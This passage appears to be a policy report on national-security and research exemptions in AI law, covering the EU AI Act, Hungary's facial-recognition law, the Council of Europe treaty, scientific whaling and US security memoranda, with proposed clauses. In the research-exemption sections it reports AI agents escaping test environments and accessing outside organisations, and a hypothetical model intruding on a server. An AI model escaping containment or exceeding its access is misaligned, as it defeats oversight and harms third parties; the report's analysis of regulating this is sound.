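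The definition does not clearly separate national security from public security, because EU law describes both in similar terms. According to Vogiatzoglou, the two differ mainly in timing and seriousness. A threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while threats to public security are general and permanent. Later, in *SpaceNet*, the Court required "sufficiently concrete circumstances" before a state could make companies keep everybody's communications data for a limited period.

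This test works reasonably well for someone deciding whether to use a system today, but Vogiatzoglou points out that it cannot work at the point of sale, because nobody knows then what threats the buyer will face three years later. A drafter who wants to rely on the Court's distinction therefore has to apply the exemption to uses as well as sales.

Governments tend to see security threats as lasting. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes a 2015 French law that allowed algorithms to search communications metadata for signs of terrorism. The authorities later extended this to websites, messaging apps and web searches, and a 2024 law added an experimental algorithm to detect foreign interference. The French parliament's intelligence committee justified the addition by calling foreign interference an "omnipresent and lasting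 threat". Under the Court's test, a threat that is always present everywhere looks more like a matter of public security than national security.

Governments can stretch the term "national security" to cover even welfare software. In 2018 the Spanish organisation Civio asked for the source code of BOSCO, a system that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The government refused on grounds of national security, and Civio won only in 2025, in Spain's Supreme Court. Serbia, which is not an EU member, gave the same reason for refusing its equality commissioner access to a welfare algorithm. Both disputes were about access to information rather than the AI Act, but they show that a government may call almost anything national security if the label is useful and nobody can check it quickly.

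### Hungary's facial-recognition law

So far, Hungary is only an example of what critics fear from the security exemption, although people often cite it as a case of actual abuse. In March 2025 its parliament passed three amendments within 24 hours and without public debate, according to Liberties' *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*. They took effect on 15 April. eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, reports that people who attended a banned protest risked fines of up to €500. The police could also use facial recognition on anyone they suspected of a petty offence, including attending such a protest.

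The amendments were aimed at Pride marches. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* estimates that between 200,000 and 300,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, and reports that observers saw facial-recognition vans at the Budapest and Pécs marches that year.

The critics' legal case, set out in EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, rests on the Act's ban on real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places and does not involve the security exemption. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the legality of Hungary's plan would depend on whether the police identified people live or from recordings afterwards. In February 2026, Prabu and Wisniak of ECNL wrote that Hungary had not invoked the national-security exemption, though they thought it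 easily could.

If Hungary had invoked the exemption, it should have lost. The Commission treats any police use of AI to deal with offences as covered by the Act, and a peaceful march does not threaten the essential functions of the state. But someone would have had to bring the case, and a government has little need for an exemption if the bans are rarely enforced. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

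Péter Magyar's party defeated Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary in April 2026, and on 4 June prosecutors dropped the charges against the organisers of the two marches, according to Wahl's *Hungary* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) reports that parliament voted 139 to 51 on 13 October to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from a 2021 child-protection law. The Court of Justice had found in April that the law breached EU law.

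The October vote probably removed the main ground for banning Pride, and with it most of the previous government's stated reason for the facial-recognition powers. It did not necessarily affect the powers themselves, which extend to every petty offence. ECNL was still campaigning for their repeal after the change of government, and there has been no report that parliament has repealed them, so they appear to remain in force.

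### How the Council of Europe worded it

The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in September 2024, covers defence, national security and research in separate paragraphs of Article 3 (Council of Europe, 2024). The defence exemption is the broadest, since "matters relating to national defence" fall outside the treaty without any conditions. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

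The national-security paragraph is worded more cautiously. A state "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national-security interests, but it may choose to. Unlike the EU's exemption, the paragraph also requires those activities to be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and to respect the state's democratic institutions.

In another respect the treaty is looser than the EU Act, because its phrase "related to" national security covers far more than the Act's "exclusively for". A database that an intelligence service shares with the police would probably be exempt under the treaty but not under Article 2(3) of the Act. The negotiators also dropped the December 2023 draft's limit to "essential" interests.

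The condition probably adds less than it seems to. The human rights obligations it mentions already bind the states, and the European Convention on Human Rights contains no general exclusion for national security, which is why Vogiatzoglou finds the treaty's exemption hard to justify. The condition also begins "with the understanding that", which leaves it unclear whether a state that breaches it loses the exemption. A national drafter who wants a similar condition should write that the exemption does not apply to any use that breaches it.

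The treaty is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* listed 21 signatories in October 2026 but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The treaty will take effect three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. Because the EU is not a member state, its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The EU has also declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so the gaps in Article 2(3) of the Act may also limit how the EU carries out the treaty.

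### Actor, purpose, product or use

Suppose a government buys a face-matching system for its intelligence service, which uses it to look for foreign agents in airport footage. Two years later, the service gives a city's police access, and they use the system to look for a shoplifter. The service also runs searches for the police when they ask. A police force in another city buys its own copy.

An exemption could depend on the actor (the intelligence service), the government's purpose in buying the system, the product, or each individual use. The table shows which activities each option would exempt.

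| Exemption attaches to | Service looks for a foreign agent | City police look for a shoplifter | Service looks for a shoplifter for the police | Other force looks for a shoplifter with its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Purpose at purchase | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Product | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Each use | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Covered |

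Outsiders can check an actor exemption most easily, because they only need a list of the exempt bodies. Its weakness is that an exempt body can do the work of a non-exempt one. The government can also widen the exemption by reclassifying bodies, for instance by moving a police unit into the intelligence service.

If the exemption depends on the purpose for which a system is bought, the supplier knows before the sale which duties apply and can plan for them. But the exemption then continues whatever the buyer does later, so if an intelligence service shares the system with the city police, their use is exempt too, which legislators did not intend. A drafter could instead end the exemption as soon as anyone uses the system for another purpose. A single police search would then bring the intelligence service's own work under the Act, so the service would refuse to share the system even in an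 emergency, or would share it secretly.

A product exemption gives the worst result here, because the same software can be used to find a spy or a shoplifter. It works much better for weapons, because police have no use for a missile's guidance system and there would be no point in examining each launch separately to decide whether the AI law applied.

Only an exemption that applies use by use produces the right result in every column. However, most duties in an AI law have to be met before a system is used. A developer tests and documents a system while building it, and cannot do so afterwards for a use that nobody mentioned. An exemption based on use therefore also needs a rule for suppliers.

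Article 2(3) combines a system's purpose at the time of sale with its later use. In this example, the original sale and the search for foreign agents are exempt, but the Act covers everything the police do, including the searches that the service runs for them. The Act bans the police from scanning a street live, with narrow exceptions such as finding missing persons, preventing an imminent threat to life and locating suspects in certain serious crimes, which do not include shoplifting. The rules for searching recorded footage are looser.

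The EU's combination is good in principle, but the police would have trouble complying because the supplier never had to document the system. No regulator would know that the police had access to the system. The police could also describe the search as a national-security matter, perhaps by claiming that the shoplifter was raising money for extremists.

### A redrafted clause

The following clause is an attempt to deal with those problems. "The Schedule" is a list of bodies attached to the law.

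1. This Act does not apply to weapons that have no use outside armed conflict.
2. This Act does not apply to the use of any other AI system by a body in the Schedule, or by a contractor on its written instructions, if the sole purpose is (a) to carry out or prepare for military operations, or (b) to counter a specific and serious threat to the essential functions of the state that is present or foreseeable.
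3. Investigating or prosecuting offences, policing assemblies, controlling borders, and deciding on jobs or benefits are not exempt uses.
4. A body that uses a system at another body's request uses it for the other body's purpose.
5. Someone who supplies a system solely for exempt uses need not register it or publish anything about it, but must test and document it as this Act requires and give the records to the buyer.
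6. Nobody may use the system for any other purpose until the regulator has received those records and the system meets this Act's requirements.
7. Anyone who relies on paragraph 2 must record the reason before the use and, if challenged, must prove that the paragraph applies.
8. Only the legislature may change the Schedule.

The redraft defines the exemption by product for weapons and by use for everything else. A use is exempt only if the body carrying it out is also on the list of exempt bodies. To exempt ordinary policing, a government would therefore have to widen both that list and the definition of a threat. It could not add bodies to the list by decree, which South Korea's law allows its government to do.

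In the example, the search for foreign agents stays exempt as long as the service can point to a specific threat. Paragraph 3 brings the police search under the Act, and paragraph 4 stops the service from running that search for the police. Paragraph 5 ensures that the records exist when the police first ask for access, so they can use the system without breaking the Act. Army recruitment software also falls under the Act because paragraph 3 mentions jobs.

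### What the redraft costs

The most obvious cost falls on suppliers. A company that sells only to an intelligence service would have to test and document its product as if it were selling to a hospital, and the staff doing that work would need security clearance. Prices would rise, and some small companies would probably stop bidding. The service would get a better-tested product, though it may prefer faster delivery.

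Paragraph 6 would slow cooperation in emergencies. If a child disappears and only the intelligence service has a suitable system, the delay could make the search too late to save the child. A drafter could let a judge authorise one urgent search before the regulator has the records. The EU already requires permission from a judge or an independent authority for live police searches of this kind, so the procedure would not be new. But this would be another exemption and would need its own limits.

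The words "specific" and "present or foreseeable" would hinder some legitimate intelligence work. A service may spend years studying a rival state's spies before it can identify any particular plot. One solution is to drop "specific" for intelligence gathered abroad and keep it for surveillance at home. Dropping it everywhere invites the French committee's argument that a permanent threat justifies indefinite surveillance.

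Some investigations also change character. When hackers shut down a hospital, the service may not know for weeks whether the hackers work for a criminal gang or a foreign government. Under the redraft, it could rely on paragraph 2 while it had real grounds to suspect a foreign government, but would have to stop once the evidence pointed to ordinary crime. Lawyers would argue about when that happened, and the service would sometimes misjudge it in good faith.

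The record of reasons in paragraph 7 would itself be a target for theft, so it should stay with the service, where an inspector with security clearance could read it, instead of going to a central office. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan wants Slovenia to go further and list every public-sector AI system in a public register, including those for national security. Such a register would make hidden police access much easier to discover, but a foreign agent could learn from a detailed entry which airports to avoid. Listing categories of system instead of individual systems would reduce that risk.

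Article 2(3) leaves security AI to national law, so EU member states can act without new EU legislation. A parliament that wants to close the gap can probably do so with a clause like the one the group proposes.

The governments that insisted on the EU's exclusion would object to most of the redraft, so its sponsor may have to concede part of it to get it through parliament. The definition of a threat in paragraph 2 is probably the least damaging part to loosen, because a court can still interpret a vague phrase narrowly. Paragraphs 4 and 5 are worth defending. Without paragraph 4, the police could get any search they want by asking the service to run it. Without paragraph 5, suppliers would not have to make test records, and a court could not obtain them later.

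## Wording a research exemption

A security exemption depends mainly on who uses a system and for what purpose. The harder question for a research exemption is when it ends, because nearly every commercial AI model begins as a research project. A company can truthfully call a model research in February and sell it in October, and the law must start applying at some point in between. The EU AI Act does not clearly define that point, and the European Commission may soon have to argue about it with two of the world's largest AI developers.

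### The two EU exemptions

Article 2(6) of the Act exempts AI models and systems, and their output, if they are developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". The exemption has no time limit as long as science remains the only purpose. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of a model that Google DeepMind built with a medical institute to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies.

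Article 2(8) exempts both commercial and scientific research, testing and development on a model or system until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. Researchers had asked for an exemption during the negotiations, but companies probably gain more from Article 2(8) than universities do, because it can cover the whole development of a product.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. For example, a company that wants to test high-risk software on real job applicants must first send the regulator a plan and get approval. It normally needs the applicants' consent too. The trial can last six months, with one extension of the same length.

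These testing rules are for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose AI agent that a developer tries out on the open internet is not necessarily high-risk. Article 2(8) does not exempt such a trial, but the Act has no testing rules written for it either. Anyone who copies the EU's wording should check that some duty applies to each activity they remove from an exemption.

The scientific exemption in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act requires a scientific purpose in both development and use. Recital 25 keeps all other AI systems under the Act even when researchers use them, so a commercial chatbot does not become exempt because a chemist asks it questions. Recital 109 is looser. It spares people who develop *or* use general-purpose models for scientific research from the duties on such models. Under that recital alone, a company that trained a model for general use and then ran it only on chemistry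 problems would escape those duties. Pistillo argues that Article 2(6) should prevail because a recital cannot override an article.

The Act does not separate science from product research, so Pistillo borrows the distinction from REACH, the EU's 2006 law on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and has a separate category for work on developing products. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be science, while finding ways to use the company's AI chips more efficiently would be product research.

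The analogy is weakest on scale. As Pistillo acknowledges, the Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law favours a broad reading of scientific research that includes privately funded work. Purpose is a better test, but an imperfect one, because a team can publish a discovery about how models learn as pure science and use it in a product a year later.

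### Staff use before release

Developers often use a model themselves before they release it, which is known as internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Internal deployment matters more now that models do some of the research that produces their successors. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern".

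Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that internal deployment generally triggers the Act. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its Dublin engineers a new coding assistant is supplying it for own use, even if nobody outside the company can buy it. The Act also covers anyone in the Union who uses a system under their own authority, and foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the Union. The company therefore could not avoid the Act by keeping the assistant in California and sending its output to Dublin. On this reading, the exemption in Article 2(8) ends when staff start using the system for ordinary work.

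The argument is persuasive for AI systems, because "own use" is hard to read any other way, but it is of limited help to regulators. Most of the Act's duties on systems concern high-risk uses such as hiring and education, which do not include coding assistance. The duties that matter most for advanced AI, such as assessing the risk of losing control of it, fall on providers of general-purpose models. Article 2(1) covers those providers when they place a model on the market but does not mention putting one into service.

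The definition of a general-purpose model strengthens this objection because it excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that its unreleased model, however capable, is not legally a general-purpose model.

Pistillo's main answer relies on the EU AI Act's Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs other components, such as a user interface, before staff can do much with it, so nearly every model in serious internal use would count. The recital makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights. However, it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant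 duties. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so the leading developers could not rely on the exception.

But Pistillo rejects the generous wording of Recital 109 because a recital cannot override an article, and a developer could use the same principle against Recital 97. The Act's articles define placing a model on the market as supplying it on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, and a model used only by the company's own staff has arguably not been supplied on any market. Pistillo responds that a recital may clarify an article, as the Court of Justice has held. The Commission's guidelines also give use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, but they do not bind the courts. The word "always" does not settle the matter either, because a model outside the definition of general-purpose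 models cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

The consequences support Pistillo's argument, because if the objection succeeds, the Act could cover a modest system inside a company but not the company's most capable model. That is a good reason for lawmakers to amend the Act, but a judge may not think it justifies stretching a definition. Pistillo calls the question open. California avoided the question in Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models.

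### The Commission's inquiry

In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and accessed outside organisations. On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission first used these powers a few weeks after the incidents, when it demanded information on safety, security and copyright from leading developers it did not name.

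*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The first requests to developers of the most advanced models included a question about whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

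The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. A spokesperson said it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open an investigation that month or in January. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales for breaking the rules.

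Whether the research exemption protects the companies is disputed. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. The Act's text supports him on this point, because a developer ends the exemption by supplying a model or system or by using it for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape is neither.

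A Commission official took a different view, telling Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform with EU customers, which the OpenAI incident affected. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such cases to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for giving a regulator the power to act, but Article 2(8) does not end the exemption when a test goes wrong.

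The Commission can probably argue better from the duties that come with a released model. It told Tech Policy Press that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If a developer has released a model, the Commission could treat an earlier escape as evidence that the developer assessed the model's risks badly. Bloomberg's sources described something similar, a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But this argument doesn't work for a model the developer never releases, unless a court accepts Pistillo's reading and the company's staff were already using the model for ordinary work.

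Other specialists are divided too. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs, though he described its recall power as covering dangerous models on the EU market. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel said there was no clear consensus on models still in testing, because lawmakers built the Act around products entering the market.

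If the Commission's broad reading succeeds, the Commission will have narrowed an exemption without changing the text. Many people would welcome the result, but a later Commission could reinterpret the same text to widen the exemption.

### Scientific whaling

Whaling provides a much longer record of what can happen to a research exemption. Article VIII of the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling lets any member government give its nationals special permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government decides how many whales they may kill and on what conditions, and the rest of the Convention does not apply to whaling under the permit. The government has to report its permits to the International Whaling Commission, the body that sets catch limits, but does not need the Commission's approval.

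Article VIII also requires whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable and lets the government decide what happens to the proceeds. This was sensible in 1946, since wasting the carcasses would have served no purpose.

For decades, companies had little reason to misuse the research permits, because they could hunt whales for meat within the commercial limits. Japan killed about 840 whales for research in the 31 years before the ban on commercial whaling, or roughly 27 a year.

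In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to reduce all commercial catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. Japan lodged an objection that would have freed it from the ban, then withdrew it under pressure from the United States. In 1987 Japan began an Antarctic research programme called JARPA, which killed about 6,700 minke whales over 18 years, and the meat was sold in Japan.

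JARPA II replaced it in 2005, with a yearly target of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010. On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, by twelve votes to four, that the JARPA II permits did not fall within the research exemption, and ordered Japan to revoke them.

The Court held that a government's own opinion cannot decide whether whaling is "for purposes of" research. It accepted that JARPA II was broadly scientific research, and that selling the meat did not by itself disqualify the programme. But it examined whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for its stated aims, without trying to establish Japan's real motives. It found that Japan had given too little thought to non-lethal methods, could not properly justify its sample sizes, and had kept its targets although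 actual catches fell far short of them. JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it, which used data from nine whales.

Japan called off the next season's Antarctic hunt. In October 2015 it withdrew its general consent to be sued at the Court over living marine resources, which made another case like Australia's much harder to bring. That December its ships returned to the Antarctic under a new research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. Japan left the Convention on 30 June 2019, resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, and ended the Antarctic hunt.

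Japan stopped killing whales for research as soon as it allowed commercial hunting again, which suggests that the research was largely a way to keep the industry going. The timing isn't conclusive, because Japan also lost the right to issue research permits under the Convention when it left. Japan could fairly argue that the 1946 text let each government decide how many whales to kill, with the expectation that it would use the meat. On that view, much of the research whaling only made heavy use of a generous exemption. But JARPA II, at least, went beyond what the exemption allowed, and the Court's decision came 27 years after the first Antarctic programme began.

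The wording of Article VIII did not change, but the 1982 ban on commercial whaling made a research permit far more valuable. While commercial whaling was legal, a permit gave whalers little extra. After Japan accepted the ban, a permit became the only lawful way for its fleet to keep hunting in the Antarctic. The exemption widened because an industry that had hunted commercially now hunted as research. Tightening a law can widen an exemption that nobody has amended, because every new duty increases the reward for qualifying.

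The same could happen with AI if a law that once required only paperwork began to require government approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would. Legislators should therefore reread the old exemptions whenever they tighten the main rules. A research exemption that was harmless in the original law may need narrower wording in the bill that adds the new duty.

### How companies might use the AI exemption

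*Red Teaming AI Policy* cites Japan's research whaling, at about 330 whales a year, as a precedent for what companies might do under Article 2(6). Companies have a financial incentive to claim the exemption. The paper reports estimates that complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 percent to development costs.

A company might claim the exemption and publish nothing, or publish results without the code and documentation needed to reproduce them. It might also use exempt research projects to hold on to scarce researchers and build up patents. Once competitors had given up, the company could turn the work into a product and only then pay for compliance. These tactics would defeat the Act's aims of supporting science and fair competition, but would not necessarily put an unsafe product on the market.

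A scenario the paper calls willful blindness is more dangerous. In many AI companies the same team does research and builds products, and datasets meant only for research sometimes end up in commercial use. A company could move work into its research division, knowing that some of it would probably reach customers, and avoid tracking what did. The Act would still cover the finished product, but perhaps nobody would know that part of it was developed without the Act's checks. Article 2(6) makes this easier because it exempts the output of scientific models as well as the models.

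All of these are hypotheses. The paper found little documented avoidance of the Act, which was still new in 2025. It included only tactics that would obey the letter of the law, defeat its purpose and save the company money or otherwise benefit it. It supported them mostly with examples from other fields. Whaling shows that such tactics can last for decades, though Japan's whalers had a government willing to issue the permits and defend them in court.

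### One model, several end dates

Suppose an American company with an office in Dublin trains a general-purpose model called Heron, using more than 10²⁵ operations.

- 1 February: training begins.
- 1 May: staff in California and Dublin start using Heron to write code and draft contracts.
- 1 September: the company tests Heron as an agent on the open internet.
- 10 September: during the test, Heron accesses a French company's server without permission.
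- 1 October: the company releases Heron in the EU.

Article 2(6) never applies, because the company always meant to sell Heron. The table shows when Article 2(8)'s exemption for research and testing would end.

| Reading | End of the exemption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release only | 1 October | Heron first reaches the market |
| Commission official | 10 September | Heron escapes its test and affects the EU market |
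| Real-world testing | 1 September, for the test only | Article 2(8) does not cover such tests |
| Pistillo | 1 May | Staff in the Union use a system that contains Heron |
| Whole lifecycle | 1 February | The duty to manage risks begins with training |

The earliest and latest dates are eight months apart. If the company cancelled the release and kept Heron for its own use, the exemption would never end under the release-only reading, even if the company used Heron for years to help design its later models. The whole-lifecycle reading might be no better in practice, because a court could decide that those duties are enforceable only after a release.

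A drafter could choose any of these dates, but 1 February is too early for a general rule. Developers abandon many training runs, and a university would have to complete paperwork for experiments that never leave the laboratory. A start date of 1 October is too late, because the French company has already suffered the intrusion by then. A rule that starts on 10 September is hard on everyone, since the developer does not learn that the law applies until after the harm, when it is too late to take precautions.

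The start of staff use on 1 May is the best trigger of the five dates because the company chooses that day and can prepare for it, and because people then begin to rely on the model for real work. The start of the online test is a good second trigger for companies that test a model on the internet before their own staff use it.

### A clause with a fixed date

The following clause turns those choices into a rule.

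1. This Act does not apply to the training of an AI model, or to testing it in a closed environment, before the model's start date.
2. The start date is the first day on which (a) anyone uses the model, or a system that contains it, for any purpose other than studying or testing that model; (b) the model connects to a computer outside the closed environment, whether or not the developer intended this; or (c) the developer gives anyone else access to the model, except to test it in a closed environment.
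3. From the start date, this Act applies as if the developer had placed the model on the market. The developer must be ready to comply by a start date that it chooses, and must comply within 14 days of one that it did not choose.
4. A version that a developer makes by training an existing model further keeps that model's start date.
5. A model that a researcher trains with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and uses solely for scientific research, stays exempt after its start date even if the researcher publishes it. Anyone who uses the model or its output to build a product or service takes on the developer's duties.
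6. The developer must record the start date when it occurs. If there is no record, the start date is the day on which training began.
7. This section does not exempt anyone from a duty that a later law adds to this Act, unless that law says so.

Heron's start date would be 1 May, so the company would need its risk assessment ready before it gave the model to its engineers. If it had kept Heron away from staff, the date would be 1 September. If it had run the September test in a closed environment and Heron had escaped on 10 September, the Act would apply from that day and the company would have two weeks to comply. Nobody would have to argue about whether an escape counts as putting a model into service.

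Without paragraph 4, a developer could add a week of training every few months and claim a new exemption each time. Paragraph 5 protects a scientist who publishes a model alongside a paper, which Wernick and Meding feared the EU Act would not do. It also stops a company from moving the results of exempt science into a product without taking on any duties. Because of the whaling ban, paragraph 7 makes legislators decide openly whether research is exempt if they later require approval before release.

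The clause would sometimes be harsh. If an engineer asked Heron to write a birthday invitation in March, that would technically bring the start date forward to March. Exempting small numbers of users would avoid this, but a company could then let its ten best engineers work with the model for a year. It is probably better to keep the strict rule and expect regulators to ignore trivial uses like the invitation.

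Companies would also try to stretch the words "studying or testing". One could describe four months of ordinary coding as an evaluation, especially if it asked the engineers for feedback. A regulator could follow the International Court of Justice and ask whether the number of users and the length of the trial were reasonable for what the company wanted to find out. Twenty engineers comparing Heron with an older model for two weeks could well be running a test, but a thousand engineers doing their normal jobs with it until the end of August are not.

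Some safety research would lose its exemption too. If the company used Heron to look for flaws in another model, that would not count as studying Heron, so it would trigger the start date. If such work were exempt, a developer could claim the exemption for much of its product research, because finding a model's flaws is also part of making a better product. A company able to train a model of Heron's size can afford to comply, and smaller research groups could usually rely on paragraph 5.

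The clause cannot settle what happens outside the legislature's territory. If the company kept Heron and its outputs in California until 1 October, the EU would have little basis for regulating the five months of staff use. The start date would still matter, because the company would have to comply in full on the day it released Heron in the EU, with no further time to prepare.

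## Putting separate rules in place of those lifted

An exempt activity can still have rules. Legislators often agree to an exemption because someone promises substitute rules written for the exempt activity. This can make sense for both sides, since a civilian regulator knows little about missile guidance, and a defence ministry can write rules that suit combat and classified networks.

The exemption and the substitute rules are usually in different documents, so there is a risk that a government will repeal the rules and keep the exemption. The United States did this in June 2026, although it kept some safeguards and promised others.

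### How national security systems left the main rules

On 28 March 2024 Shalanda Young, the White House budget director, sent federal agencies a memorandum called *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young 2024). It required agencies to follow minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, but one sentence excluded AI "being used as a component of a National Security System".

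The legal definition of that term covers intelligence and military systems, as well as any other system the government keeps classified. The exclusion therefore depended on the system, not the agency. The Pentagon's ordinary office software stayed under the budget office's rules, but an agency could exempt a hiring tool by moving it to a classified network, even if the tool did the same work there.

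The substitute rules came seven months later. President Joe Biden had promised them in an executive order of October 2023, according to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On 24 October 2024 he issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), accompanied by the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). According to the framework, either it or the budget office's memorandum and its successors would govern all AI use by federal agencies, except for a few activities that both documents left out, such as basic research.

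Agencies had 180 days, until late April 2025, to start following the framework's risk practices. By then Donald Trump was president. On 5 June 2026, he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the Biden White House wrote the framework to carry out a section of NSM-25, so it almost certainly counts as associated guidance. The status of the policies that agencies wrote under the framework is less clear. NSPM-11 directs agencies to update their policies once new guidance arrives, so some of the old ones may have stayed in force in the meantime.

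### The two regimes compared

| | Framework, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine | Three: censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | Seven listed activities and a general definition | No such category |
| Testing | Realistic tests before high-impact use, with independent review where practicable | Tests for AI across the security agencies; standard methods due in 120 days |
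| Reporting | Yearly inventory for the national security adviser; some public reports | Left to a governance policy due in 90 days |
| Waivers | From risk practices, for up to a year, renewable | From the duty to end certain companies' contracts, for up to a year |
| Civil liberties | Specific tasks for oversight officers; checks for bias | General duty to respect the Constitution and privacy law; commanders and agency heads accountable |

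The greatest loss was the list of prohibited uses. The framework banned agencies from using AI to infer someone's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, and in most cases from using it to read people's emotions. Agencies also could not let AI make the final decision on anyone's immigration status, use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained supervisors, or let it replace the human in decisions to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 contains none of these bans, though other laws and policies may still restrict some of the same uses.

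The old list was weaker than it looks, though. Some of its bans covered only conduct that was already illegal, such as "unlawfully" disadvantaging people because of their race. All nine applied only when an agency used AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing the forbidden thing, so doing it by accident did not break the ban. NSPM-11's bans have no such condition, but its ban on unlawful surveillance adds little because that surveillance was already illegal.

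The framework's high-impact category covered the uses where agencies had to take the most care, including tracking people in real time by their biometrics for military or police action, and labelling someone a suspected terrorist. Before such a use, an agency had to follow twelve practices, such as weighing the benefits against the risks, training the operators and checking whether the system worked worse for some groups of people. Without the category, presidential policy no longer distinguishes a translation tool from a system that helps decide who may board a plane.

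NSPM-11 requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" for AI systems throughout the security agencies, while the framework required its tests only for high-impact uses and uses that affect federal staff. The new tests are meant to ensure that systems are secure, reliable and available, but the memorandum doesn't mention testing whether they treat people fairly. It also leaves out the framework's rule that an agency should not use a high-impact system unless a realistic test shows that it works.

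The framework let an agency's chief AI officer waive a risk practice for a particular system, with written reasons. The officer had to report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish the number of waivers every year. NSPM-11 has no such waivers because it lists no practices to waive.

Some civil-liberties oversight has survived because it never depended on the framework. A 2007 statute requires the main security agencies to have privacy and civil liberties officers, and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute. The officers therefore kept their posts and general duties, but they lost the AI tasks the framework had given them, including reporting every waiver and the agency's reasons for it.

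### Why the administration replaced the rules

NSPM-11 says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations kept new technology from soldiers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum adds that NSM-25 imposed "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

The complaint about bureaucracy is reasonable, because twelve practices, a governance board and a yearly inventory take time. An agency that complies carefully may field a useful system months after a rival country does. The "ideological mandates" are probably the checks for bias, but those checks also bear on accuracy, since a face-matching system that often misidentifies one group is worse at finding spies. The framework has no rule that favours a single supplier, so that complaint seems to be about how agencies bought AI rather than about the safeguards.

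The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect rights without explaining how. This is true of the memorandum itself, but EPIC was writing on 9 June, almost three months before the new governance policy was due.

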